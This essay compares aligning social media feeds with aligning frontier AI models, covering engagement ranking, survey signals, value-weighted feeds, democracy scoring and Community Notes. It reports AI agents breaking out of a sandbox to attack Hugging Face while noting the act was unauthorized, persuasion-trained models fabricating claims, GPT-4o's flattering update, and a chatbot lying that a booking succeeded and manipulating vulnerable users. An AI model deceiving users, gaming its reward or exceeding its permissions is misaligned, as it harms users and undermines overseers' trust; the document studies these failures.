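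Good intentions help less in aligning a frontier model than in aligning a feed. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a charity running the same tests with the same safeguards would have had the same problem. A developer's motives mainly affect how much it spends on safety and how long it is willing to wait.

### Capability frozen at today's level

If nobody ever built an AI model more capable than today's, feeds would still rank posts by predicted reactions, and the resulting harms would continue. These harms don't depend on very advanced AI, since Twitter's ranking was already favouring angry political tweets in early 2023. They could even increase as creators learned more about what the ranking rewards.

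If AI progress froze in October 2026, many of the harms people fear from frontier models would not arise, because a permanent loss of control would probably take systems considerably more capable than today's. Existing models would still be unsafe, since some can already carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which would very likely never have happened if progress had stopped in 2023. The freeze would give developers time to build better sandboxes and monitoring before the next generation arrived. Extra time would help a feed's operator less, because the operator has been able to change the ranking all along.

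### Which methods carry over

Both problems require learning what people want from scarce, imperfect evidence. Stray and colleagues recommend asking people for considered judgements, and some technology companies already use a version of this called the regret test. A developer of frontier models can likewise ask a programmer a month later whether the code an agent wrote was any good. Since such answers are hard to collect, Vendrov and Nixon suggest active learning, in which the system helps choose the questions. If a model is 99% sure that people will regret reading post A and only 50% sure about post B, the operator should ask about B next.

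The 2021 paper also proposes using inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method treats a stated objective as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, without assuming that it holds everywhere. Suppose a platform's staff decided to count comments after looking at family news, where nearly every comment is friendly. Their choice could reflect a wish for more comments of any kind or just more friendly ones. These aims conflict on political posts. Post A would get 20 comments, 5 of them friendly, and post B would get 8, all friendly. A cautious system could score each post under both aims and keep the lower score. A would then score 5 and B would score 8, so B would rank first, although the stated objective favours A.

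An agent could apply the same reasoning to its instructions. "Find the answer" and "solve the exercise inside the sandbox" call for the same behavior until the agent discovers a way out. But inferring intent only helps if the agent acts on it, and a failure to infer what OpenAI intended may not explain the July attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued.

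Methods for combining the wishes of several groups could also serve both fields. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food delivery service for which drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. The service then combined the models' rankings by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. The service's designers reported that food went where it should more often and that people considered the new system fairer. This kind of voting can't remove disagreement. If the three equal groups who ranked friends, news and entertainment in a cycle voted this way, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, each feed would get 3 points and the vote would be a tie.

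The most useful lessons from feeds may be about hostile outsiders. Intelligence agencies try to influence elections through large recommenders, and businesses try to raise their own rankings. Vendrov and Nixon argue that such attackers have far greater resources than any team a company could hire to test its defences. A method that kept a feed aligned despite these attacks would have passed a very hard test.

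Tests for deception are of little use on an ordinary ranker, because it outputs probabilities rather than explanations or promises, and engineers can check those probabilities against what users went on to do. OpenAI is now using more computing power to monitor the reasoning its models write down as they work, but an ordinary ranker doesn't write any. Containment is also of little use, because a sandbox is meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it, and a feed has to affect people to do its job. Fully containing a feed would mean switching it off, so the closest substitute is to try a new ranking on a small group first, which limits how many people it can harm.

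### One problem or two

Imbue describes Hadfield-Menell's subject as the design of algorithms that pursue the intended goals of users, designers and society. The recommender paper he worked on names the same three parties, and Carvalho likewise defines the recommender alignment problem by analogy with the general one. On this view, aligning a feed and aligning a frontier model are variants of a single problem, because in each case somebody optimises a measure that omits part of what matters. OpenAI's account of the July incident offers some support, since OpenAI attributes the agents' cheating to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's example is an old boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race, and a feed full of clickbait is a similar case.

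If the problems are so similar, work on one should help with the other. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the AGI alignment problem. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had calculated that doubling the effort on AGI alignment, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon multiplied the two figures to get a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1%. This is little better than a guess, since they could also imagine recommenders solving 0.1% or 90% of the problem.

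Their critic accepted that the two kinds of work need similar skills, but thought that anyone mainly concerned about AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, which probably wouldn't be feeds. Vendrov and Nixon themselves thought the most serious objection was that companies might align recommenders anyway. Some of the help has since gone the other way, from work on general-purpose AI to feeds. Vendrov and Nixon had listed understanding natural language among the shared problems, and progress on general-purpose language models later allowed Piccardi and colleagues to pick hostile posts out of people's feeds.

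Jha and colleagues think that the shared name "alignment" does damage because it hides the fact that researchers are trying to align different things, and that progress towards one ideal can set back another. They want researchers to specify where a harm comes from and what kind of harm it is. Facebook's 2018 change and the July incident show why that matters. A company that keeps a harmful ranking for engagement needs a reason to give it up, which better sandboxes won't provide. A developer whose agents have broken into another company already has plenty of reasons to stop them, but needs to know how.

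Treating feed alignment and frontier model alignment as one problem helps explain how a system ends up with a bad objective. It explains much less about why the harm continues after people notice it, and the choice of remedy depends mostly on that reason.

### Could feeds pose an existential risk?

Some people fear that feeds could be as dangerous as frontier models. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology argues that social media algorithms are an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future.

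The film prompted the discussion in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* One sceptic there agreed that many effects of social media were terrible but couldn't see how they would cause an existential catastrophe, except perhaps if surveillance by technology companies made a global dystopia permanent. Another cited research suggesting that fake news is a smaller problem than people think and that echo chambers are not pervasive.

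A supporter of Harris's claim appealed to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system's capability doesn't depend on its purpose. A system with a trivial purpose, such as choosing videos, could therefore still be dangerous. By 2020 companies had put more money and computing power into recommenders than into OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and the supporter thought recommenders might remain the most sophisticated optimisers. A sceptic answered that AGI could by definition do everything a recommender does and more, so the reasons to fear AGI don't necessarily apply to feeds. Later events have supported the sceptic, since the systems that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 were general-purpose models.

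The discussion also produced a better argument, that feeds could be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls risk factors, which make other disasters more likely. For example, fewer people would work on stopping a deadly pandemic if a feed kept everyone occupied with political scandals. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* applies this to AI. Bad recommendations would leave the public and politicians badly informed, and those politicians might then make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. The post focuses less on false news than on important news that nobody sees, and gives the example of a United Nations climate report that came out at the same time as the footballer Lionel Messi's transfer to Paris Saint-Germain.

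A small effect could matter if the argument is right. To take invented figures, if bad ranking raised the chance of governments mishandling a dangerous technology from 20% to 21%, and one in ten such mistakes ended in catastrophe, ranking would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The experiments that measured people's knowledge of politics or the news give little support to the claim that bad ranking makes such mistakes more likely, since no alternative feed significantly improved that knowledge. But these experiments could not detect how ranking affects politicians and newspapers, and much of the danger would have to come through them.

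In a longer contribution to the 2020 discussion, one commenter suggests that algorithms might gradually lead people to want whatever is cheap and easy to supply, until they consented to lives that most people today would find diminished. The commenter compares this to a scam, in which nobody forces the victim to hand over the money. This would extend the problem of Bob and the conspiracy posts to a whole civilisation, and it would be just as hard for the people affected to recognise. But the commenter isn't sure that it would count as an existential risk, and notes that Nietzsche and Huxley complained of a similar drift long before social media. If the drift is that old, changing how feeds rank posts is unlikely to stop it.

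Even *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* suggests working on feeds mainly to readers who expect advanced AI to be more than ten years away. Better recommendations could change what governments do about AI only after changing what voters and politicians know.

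## Language models in feeds, and chatbots trained on user approval

Feeds and frontier models increasingly overlap. Language models now read posts for feeds and generate some of what feeds show, and developers have trained chatbots on the kinds of user reactions that feeds record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a tweet quoted by the newsletter jasmi.news that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs." Whether feeds are misaligned depends on whose goals they should serve. The same question applies to ChatGPT, because its users can approve of answers that don't help them.

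### Language models that rank

X's feed ranker is adapted from a language model but still only predicts users' reactions, although Elon Musk says the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025. The ranker bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

X also uses models that do examine the content of posts. In May 2026 it released code for Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories, detects spam and helps enforce the platform's rules. Mick reports that Grok can also label posts that seem to push people to reply, and that, according to X, the ranking then ignores predicted replies to those posts. Mick could not confirm that X has switched this on. If it has, a language model's labels now affect which predicted replies count towards a post's ranking, which could correct part of the fault that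 Nikita Bier blamed for ragebait. Writers who depend on replies would then have a reason to look for wording that Grok doesn't recognise.

A language model can also do the ranking itself. Ghasemian and colleagues tried this with YouTube's recommendations, using the viewing histories of 97 American adults. For each of 9,848 short stretches of viewing, they gave a language model summaries of the ten videos the person had just watched and of up to 30 that YouTube recommended next. They asked it to rank the recommendations by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. In a second version, they also told it to broaden the range of topics and views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. No viewer saw the new rankings, so the test did not measure how people would have reacted to them.

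The table gives the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. A value of 0.5 means the ranking neither favours nor disfavours such videos. The figures cover right-leaning viewing histories, which made up most of the data.

| Language model | Asked only to match the viewer | Also asked to broaden the range and demote extreme videos |
|---|---|---|
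| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

YouTube's own order scored 0.48, so two of the three models moved extreme videos up when asked only for a good match. But ranking the videos by embedding similarity, a much simpler method, scored 0.68, so the problem seems to come from following a person's history too closely, which doesn't require a language model. The added instructions brought all three models below YouTube's score, and their rankings still matched viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's did. These figures are rough because human reviewers disagreed with 38% of the classifier's "problematic" labels.

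A language model used this way has no more options than an ordinary ranker, because it can only reorder existing videos, but its objective is harder to determine. Ghasemian and colleagues also invented viewing histories of strongly partisan videos on one subject. They then had models choose between videos on the same subject from the opposite side and videos on other subjects from the same side. For abortion and immigration, the models prioritised subject over side. For elections, they tended to favour the viewer's side, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. When the researchers explicitly asked for partisan videos, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests.

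An engineer could not have predicted either result from the wording of the prompt. A ranker that reads text might also follow instructions hidden in a video's transcript, which is not a risk for one that uses only likes and viewing times. In these ways a language model brings some of a frontier model's unpredictability into the feed, though all it can do there is reorder a list.

### Feeds whose posts a model generates

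An ordinary feed can't show an outrageous post if none of the candidates is outrageous, even if outrage would draw the most replies. A system that also generates posts can write one. With 1,000 choices for each word, there are 10³³ possible eleven-word sequences, more than the number of ways to fill ten places in a feed from 1,500 candidates. Most would be gibberish, but some would be false claims that nobody has made before, which the system could tailor to one reader.

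OpenAI began rolling out Sora, a social media app for AI-generated video, around the start of October 2025. At the launch, the company acknowledged the risks quoted in the title of O'Brien's report, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (2025). ("Slop" is a common term for low-quality AI content.) The launch is better evidence that a company wanted such a feed than that people did, because it doesn't show whether the app kept its audience.

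As long as people decide which videos to request, the ranking affects what the model makes only by showing those people what does well. The operator could bypass them by training the model directly on the audience's reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in simulation. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch represents competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

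El and Zou had two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, write social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between two posts about the same article. The researchers then trained each model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' reasons. They repeated this with sales pitches for Amazon products and campaign statements for congressional candidates. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

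Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the results for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before training and after the second version of training.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
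| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The paper reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means that simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen's post to the untrained one's in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The increase in disinformation was about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but its disinformation fell, so the result most relevant to feeds held for only one of the two models. Some of the errors were small. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78.

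Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests that a model trained on simulated customers can learn to persuade real ones. It doesn't show that false claims persuaded people, because the researchers asked them only which pitch made them more likely to buy.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a different setting. The researchers trained small Qwen models to argue as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward depended only on how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. Against a stubborn juror, fabrications rose from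 about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

This supports El and Zou's general argument but does not repeat their experiment, since the prosecutors had no rivals and no social media audience. The same language model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so any peculiarity in its judgement could have affected both. Wei and colleagues also found that honest techniques, such as appeals to logic, were associated with greater persuasion. A model could earn the reward without lying, but the reward did not favour an honest argument over an equally persuasive dishonest one. Combining instructions, examples of honest argument and a penalty for misconduct gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty. Some fabrications were probably mistakes, because the models became worse at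 recognising their own inventions during training.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

ChatGPT is a much larger case and involved real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

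OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, much as a value model combines several predicted reactions. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes, based on an early assessment, that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

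Suppose, using invented figures, that the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer totals 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If the two count equally, the honest answer totals 1.3 and the flattering one 1.4, so training favours flattery. Giving replies more weight in a feed's ranking can move an argument to the top in the same way.

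OpenAI's checks before the release resembled a social media platform's. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery yet and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong call and promised to block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. Its A/B tests also measure how much people use the model, so using them to choose between versions could favour a chatbot that prolongs conversations, even if nobody trains it to.

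jasmi.news argues that this was an alignment problem, but not one in the model, because OpenAI could make GPT-4o less obsequious and soon did. On this view the conflict lay between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want from AI and what they reward with a thumbs-up. That explains why OpenAI released the update. But OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days of seeing the effect. It was therefore a failure of direct alignment, like clickbait, rather than a conflict of interest, as Facebook's delay over its formula in 2020 seems to have been.

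OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people grow tired of. But it also brings back the problem of Bob and the conspiracy posts, since a system trained on how satisfied people are months later can score better by changing what satisfies them.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Several months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined how far training on user approval could change a chatbot's behavior. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

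In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rated encouragement highly. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because those who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later answers more highly.

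That last behaviour resembles user tampering, since the chatbot influenced users' actions in order to raise its future ratings. But the researchers designed their simulated users to reward it, and they call this setting unrealistic. None of the experiments can show how often real people reward such answers.

Williams and colleagues argue that a chatbot trained on user approval can learn harmful behaviour even if only a few users reward it. They described some simulated users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. When just 2% belonged to the gullible group, the chatbot still learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the rest suitable advice. Two per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people. An A/B test could make the problem worse by favouring a version that only a few users prefer. If 980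 of 1,000 users rated both versions the same, and the other 20 changed from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, approval would rise by two percentage points and the new version would win.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write down its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, which could mislead anyone relying on that reasoning to detect manipulation.

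The chatbot learned all this from rewards for only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten exchanges added little harm, probably because the method became unstable. Myopic training can remove a recommender's incentive for user tampering, but it would not have stopped the booking assistant from lying, because the assistant earned its reward as soon as it lied.

### What carries over to an ordinary ranker

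A thumbs-up is the same kind of proxy as a like, and Williams and colleagues point out that deploying a system, collecting reactions and retraining it is already standard practice for recommenders. The chatbots could do more than a recommender to earn approval, however, because they could write. With the booking assistant's reward, X's ranker could have learned to show people posts they would rate highly, but it could not have told anyone that a booking had succeeded. The lies and fabrications in these experiments are therefore evidence of how poor rewards affect systems that can write, not evidence that a ranker would deceive its users, let alone its engineers.

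Targeting vulnerable people is more likely to carry over to feeds, because it doesn't require language. A ranker already makes separate predictions for each user, so it could show betting posts to someone who can't resist them without changing anyone else's feed. Averages across users would hide this, as they did with the chatbot.

The experiments also don't show the danger that most worries researchers who study frontier models, which is a model trying to escape or prevent its own correction. El and Zou, Wei and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues trained fairly small models on narrow tasks and report no such behavior, and GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it.

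The two kinds of system would be much harder to tell apart if a single agent chose posts, wrote new ones, talked to each reader and was rewarded for every person still using it months later. X's ranker, Sora and ChatGPT each do part of that work.

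## Ranking by something other than engagement

A value model can add up any numbers an operator can attach to a post, not just the chances of a like or a reply. Researchers and operators have tried ranking by predicted survey answers, the values a user wants to see, a measure of hostility to democracy, and approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Each reflects somebody's goals more directly than engagement does, but each is a new proxy with its own gaps.

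### Predicting survey answers

The simplest way to find out whether a post was worth someone's time is to ask them. Operators survey a small random sample of users, train a model on the answers, and use it to predict how everyone else would answer. They then add this prediction to the value model with its own weight.

With Twitter's 2023 weights, post A, which the user would probably like, scored 0.185, and post B, which the user would probably reply to, scored 0.83. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of saying that A was worth their time and a 30% chance of saying so about B. If the operator multiplies these probabilities by a weight of 3 and adds them to the scores, A's total is 0.185 + 1.8 = 1.985 and B's is 0.83 + 0.9 = 1.73, so A ranks above B. B would still rank first with any weight below 2.15.

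*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what platform staff and academics agreed on at the workshop that Milli and colleagues describe. Five of the seven platforms there already used surveys about individual posts. Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over counting likes and replies, because a small group of users often produces most of those. Surveys can also clarify what a like means, since someone who likes a picture of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

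The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is roughly linear, posts whose predicted answers are two standard deviations above average will get actual answers that average only 0.4 standard deviations above. Such predictions help over thousands of posts but are unreliable for any one of them.

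Operators also use quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. Paid raters assign some, and classifiers trained on people's labels assign others. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

Cunningham and colleagues collected results from company statements and leaked documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically test a change for one or two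 weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In the last two cases, a test that short would probably have made the worse feed look better.

These results concern quality scores more than surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. They also caution that changes to ranking rarely shift broad measures such as well-being detectably. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about its change to "meaningful social interactions", it found no difference in general well-being. Narrow goals are easier to reach. One platform found that it could protect teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers, but that making people happier was quite difficult.

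Ranking by survey treats the user as the principal and uses the predicted answer to one question as the proxy. The main objection is that the answer depends on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most answers are near the top of the scale. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering five options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with "good" second from the bottom.

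Operators can test several wordings of a survey question and keep the one whose answers best match other evidence of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this also lets operators look for an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, users' answers affected ranking mainly where users already agreed with the company.

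### Letting users weight their values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask users what they care about in general, instead of asking about one post at a time. They use the list of nineteen values from the audit of X. GPT-4o reads each post, including its pictures and links, and scores it on every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by

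score = Σ (weight of the value × the post's score on that value)

Suppose an engineer announces her promotion and thanks her team in post A, which scores 5 for achievement and 2 for caring. Post B asks for volunteers at a food bank and scores 0 for achievement and 5 for caring. If a user weights caring at 1 and achievement at 0.25, A totals 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 and B totals 5, so B ranks first. If a user weights achievement at 1 and caring at −0.5, A totals 5 − 1 = 4 and B totals −2.5, so A ranks first.

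If the first user later raises achievement to 1, A's score rises to 7 and A passes B, although B expresses caring far more strongly. Posts that express several values score high under this formula, while a notice about a cancelled train may express none and score 0. In the researchers' experiments, the new rankings contained more of every broad group of values than X's rankings did.

The first experiment tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by a particular value. In March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own For You posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 89.7% of the time for caring but only 47.1% for respect, which the researchers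 defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Some could change only one value, others up to five, and others all nineteen. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. Combined values are harder to recognise, probably because people have to keep track of several influences on the order of posts.

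The researchers also took 188 feeds from people who could use all the sliders and compared each with X's order for the same posts. The average rank correlation was 0.06, so only about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. But a randomly shuffled feed would also have a correlation near 0 with X's, so the difference between the two orders doesn't show that the new order is better. The experiments measured recognition rather than preference, and each participant used the system only once.

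This method treats the individual user as the principal. Its proxy for what the user wants combines what people say they value with a language model's judgment of what posts express. The weights stay fixed until the user changes them, so the system cannot raise its score by changing what the user reacts to. Penalties for shifting users' preferences serve the same purpose in systems that learn from reactions.

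A practical objection is that few people would touch the sliders. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust their ranking other than by following accounts. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people turned on hidden like counts when the setting was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. Whoever chose the sliders' default weights would therefore be choosing the values behind most people's rankings.

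One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent. An operator could also infer the weights from past behaviour, but that would mean relying on engagement again. Some people at the workshop suggested letting users describe what they want to an AI assistant. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write out a description.

### Whether matched values make an echo chamber

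Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited participants from across the political spectrum because people's values differ with their politics. A user who turns tradition down to −1 may therefore remove many conservatives' posts without meaning to. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences had a similar fault, showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest limiting how far users can shift their exposure to any value away from what the rest of the population sees. If nine-tenths of users see at least three posts about tradition in every hundred, for example, the software could show everyone at least three. It could also mix in posts that express opposing values but still appeal widely. Both ideas are untested. Such a limit would also make society a second principal, because it overrules the user so that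 citizens see what they should know about one another.

Nobody has shown that value-matched feeds cause echo chambers. That would take an experiment that recorded which views people saw over months of using such a feed and compared them with those seen by people using the platform's own ranking.

### Scoring posts for harm to democracy

A feed that matches its users' values can still harm others. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) try to account for society's interest in the ranking. Their method turns a measure that social scientists already use into a score for posts.

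Jia and colleagues started from the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues later used on X. Political scientists had measured these attitudes in people, with questions such as whether a party should accept losing an election. Jia's team instead rated how much a post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 to 3, and added up the ratings for a total between 8 and 24. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. The team then gave GPT-4 the same instructions. On 200 posts that had not been used to refine the instructions, GPT-4's totals correlated with the researchers' at 0.75.

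In the first experiment, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans were divided among seven groups. Six groups each read 60 political posts on an imitation social media site, which took about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. The table compares each group's dislike of the other party, in degrees on the feeling thermometer, with that of a group whose feed showed the posts with the most reactions first.

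| What participants saw | Difference in dislike of the other party | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring posts at the bottom | −4.97 | Yes |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.48 | Yes |
| High-scoring posts behind a warning | −3.21 | No |
| A balance of left and right | −0.95 | No |
| Chronological order | −4.82 | Yes |
| No feed | −8.07 | Yes |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom reduced hostility, but so did sorting by date, and people who saw no posts were the least hostile. The experiment is therefore better evidence against ranking political posts by total reactions than for moving anti-democratic posts down. The experiment's feeds also contained only political posts, which make up only a few percent of ordinary feeds, so Piccardi and colleagues' smaller effect on real X feeds is a better guide to what a platform could expect.

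A second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's scores and found a 5.5-degree difference from the engagement feed. In both experiments, the effect was clearer among people weakly attached to their party than among strong partisans. The first experiment also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings, and no feed changed it.

The principal here is society, and the proxy is a language model's estimate of how a post will affect its readers' attitudes. On the scale for support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4's instructions assign a 2 to a post that contains partisan name-calling or exaggeration but supports no such practice. A post with name-calling, exaggeration and support for an undemocratic practice gets a 3. The instructions include no rating for a calm, polite argument that a party should ignore an election result. The ranking could therefore lower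 an angry post exposing election fraud further than a polite post defending it. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers on this scale was slightly worse than chance, partly because nearly all the test posts had a rating of 1.

Critics may also object that an operator should not demote lawful political opinions. Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already favour some values over others, only less openly. They also found that participants were more likely to say the site threatened freedom of expression when it added warnings to posts, but not when it moved or replaced them. This finding only partly answers the objection, because readers can see a warning but may not notice that a post is missing or further down.

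### Ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking favors posts that opposed groups both approve of, which lets an operator avoid deciding which opinions are harmful. The best-known example is Community Notes, the short corrections that users of X write for misleading posts. X publishes a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the software recognises different points of view without asking anyone their politics. They developed the method at Twitter, where Community Notes was first called Birdwatch. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

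predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the user's leniency, fᵤ is the user's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. X uses iₙ, the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint and leniency, to decide whether to publish the note.

Training adjusts all these numbers until the predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. Users who consistently agree in their ratings end up with similar viewpoint values. The model predicts approval when a user's viewpoint and a note's slant have the same sign, which makes their product positive, and disapproval when the signs differ. Approval from users on the note's own side therefore does little to raise iₙ, because the product already accounts for it.

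In a simplified case, 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1, μ is 0.5, and everyone is equally lenient, so iᵤ is 0. Note A gets helpful ratings from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, and note B gets them from 70% of each. A simple count of helpful ratings puts A first, 820 to 700. In the model, A's ratings give 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9 and 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.1, so fₙ is 0.4 and iₙ is 0. For B, fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.2. B therefore ranks higher, since A's slant accounts for all of its popularity.

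In surveys of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen this way improved people's understanding of misleading tweets and appealed to people of different parties more than notes chosen by a simpler vote. On Twitter itself, people who saw the notes were less likely to reshare the tweets. All the researchers worked for Twitter, but the company published the algorithm and data, so outsiders can check the selection.

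The formula measures agreement rather than truth, so a note that one side rejects gets a low score whether it is correct or false. This is a reasonable tradeoff for Community Notes, because leaving out a good correction is usually less harmful than publishing a bad one under X's name. It is a more serious fault in a feed, where important news often divides people.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested ranking by agreement in feeds, using a language model instead of votes. In one of its five alternatives, Diverse Approval, the model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The extension then replaced other posts about politics and social issues with ones that passed. This partly answers the worry about news, because the replacements were also political.

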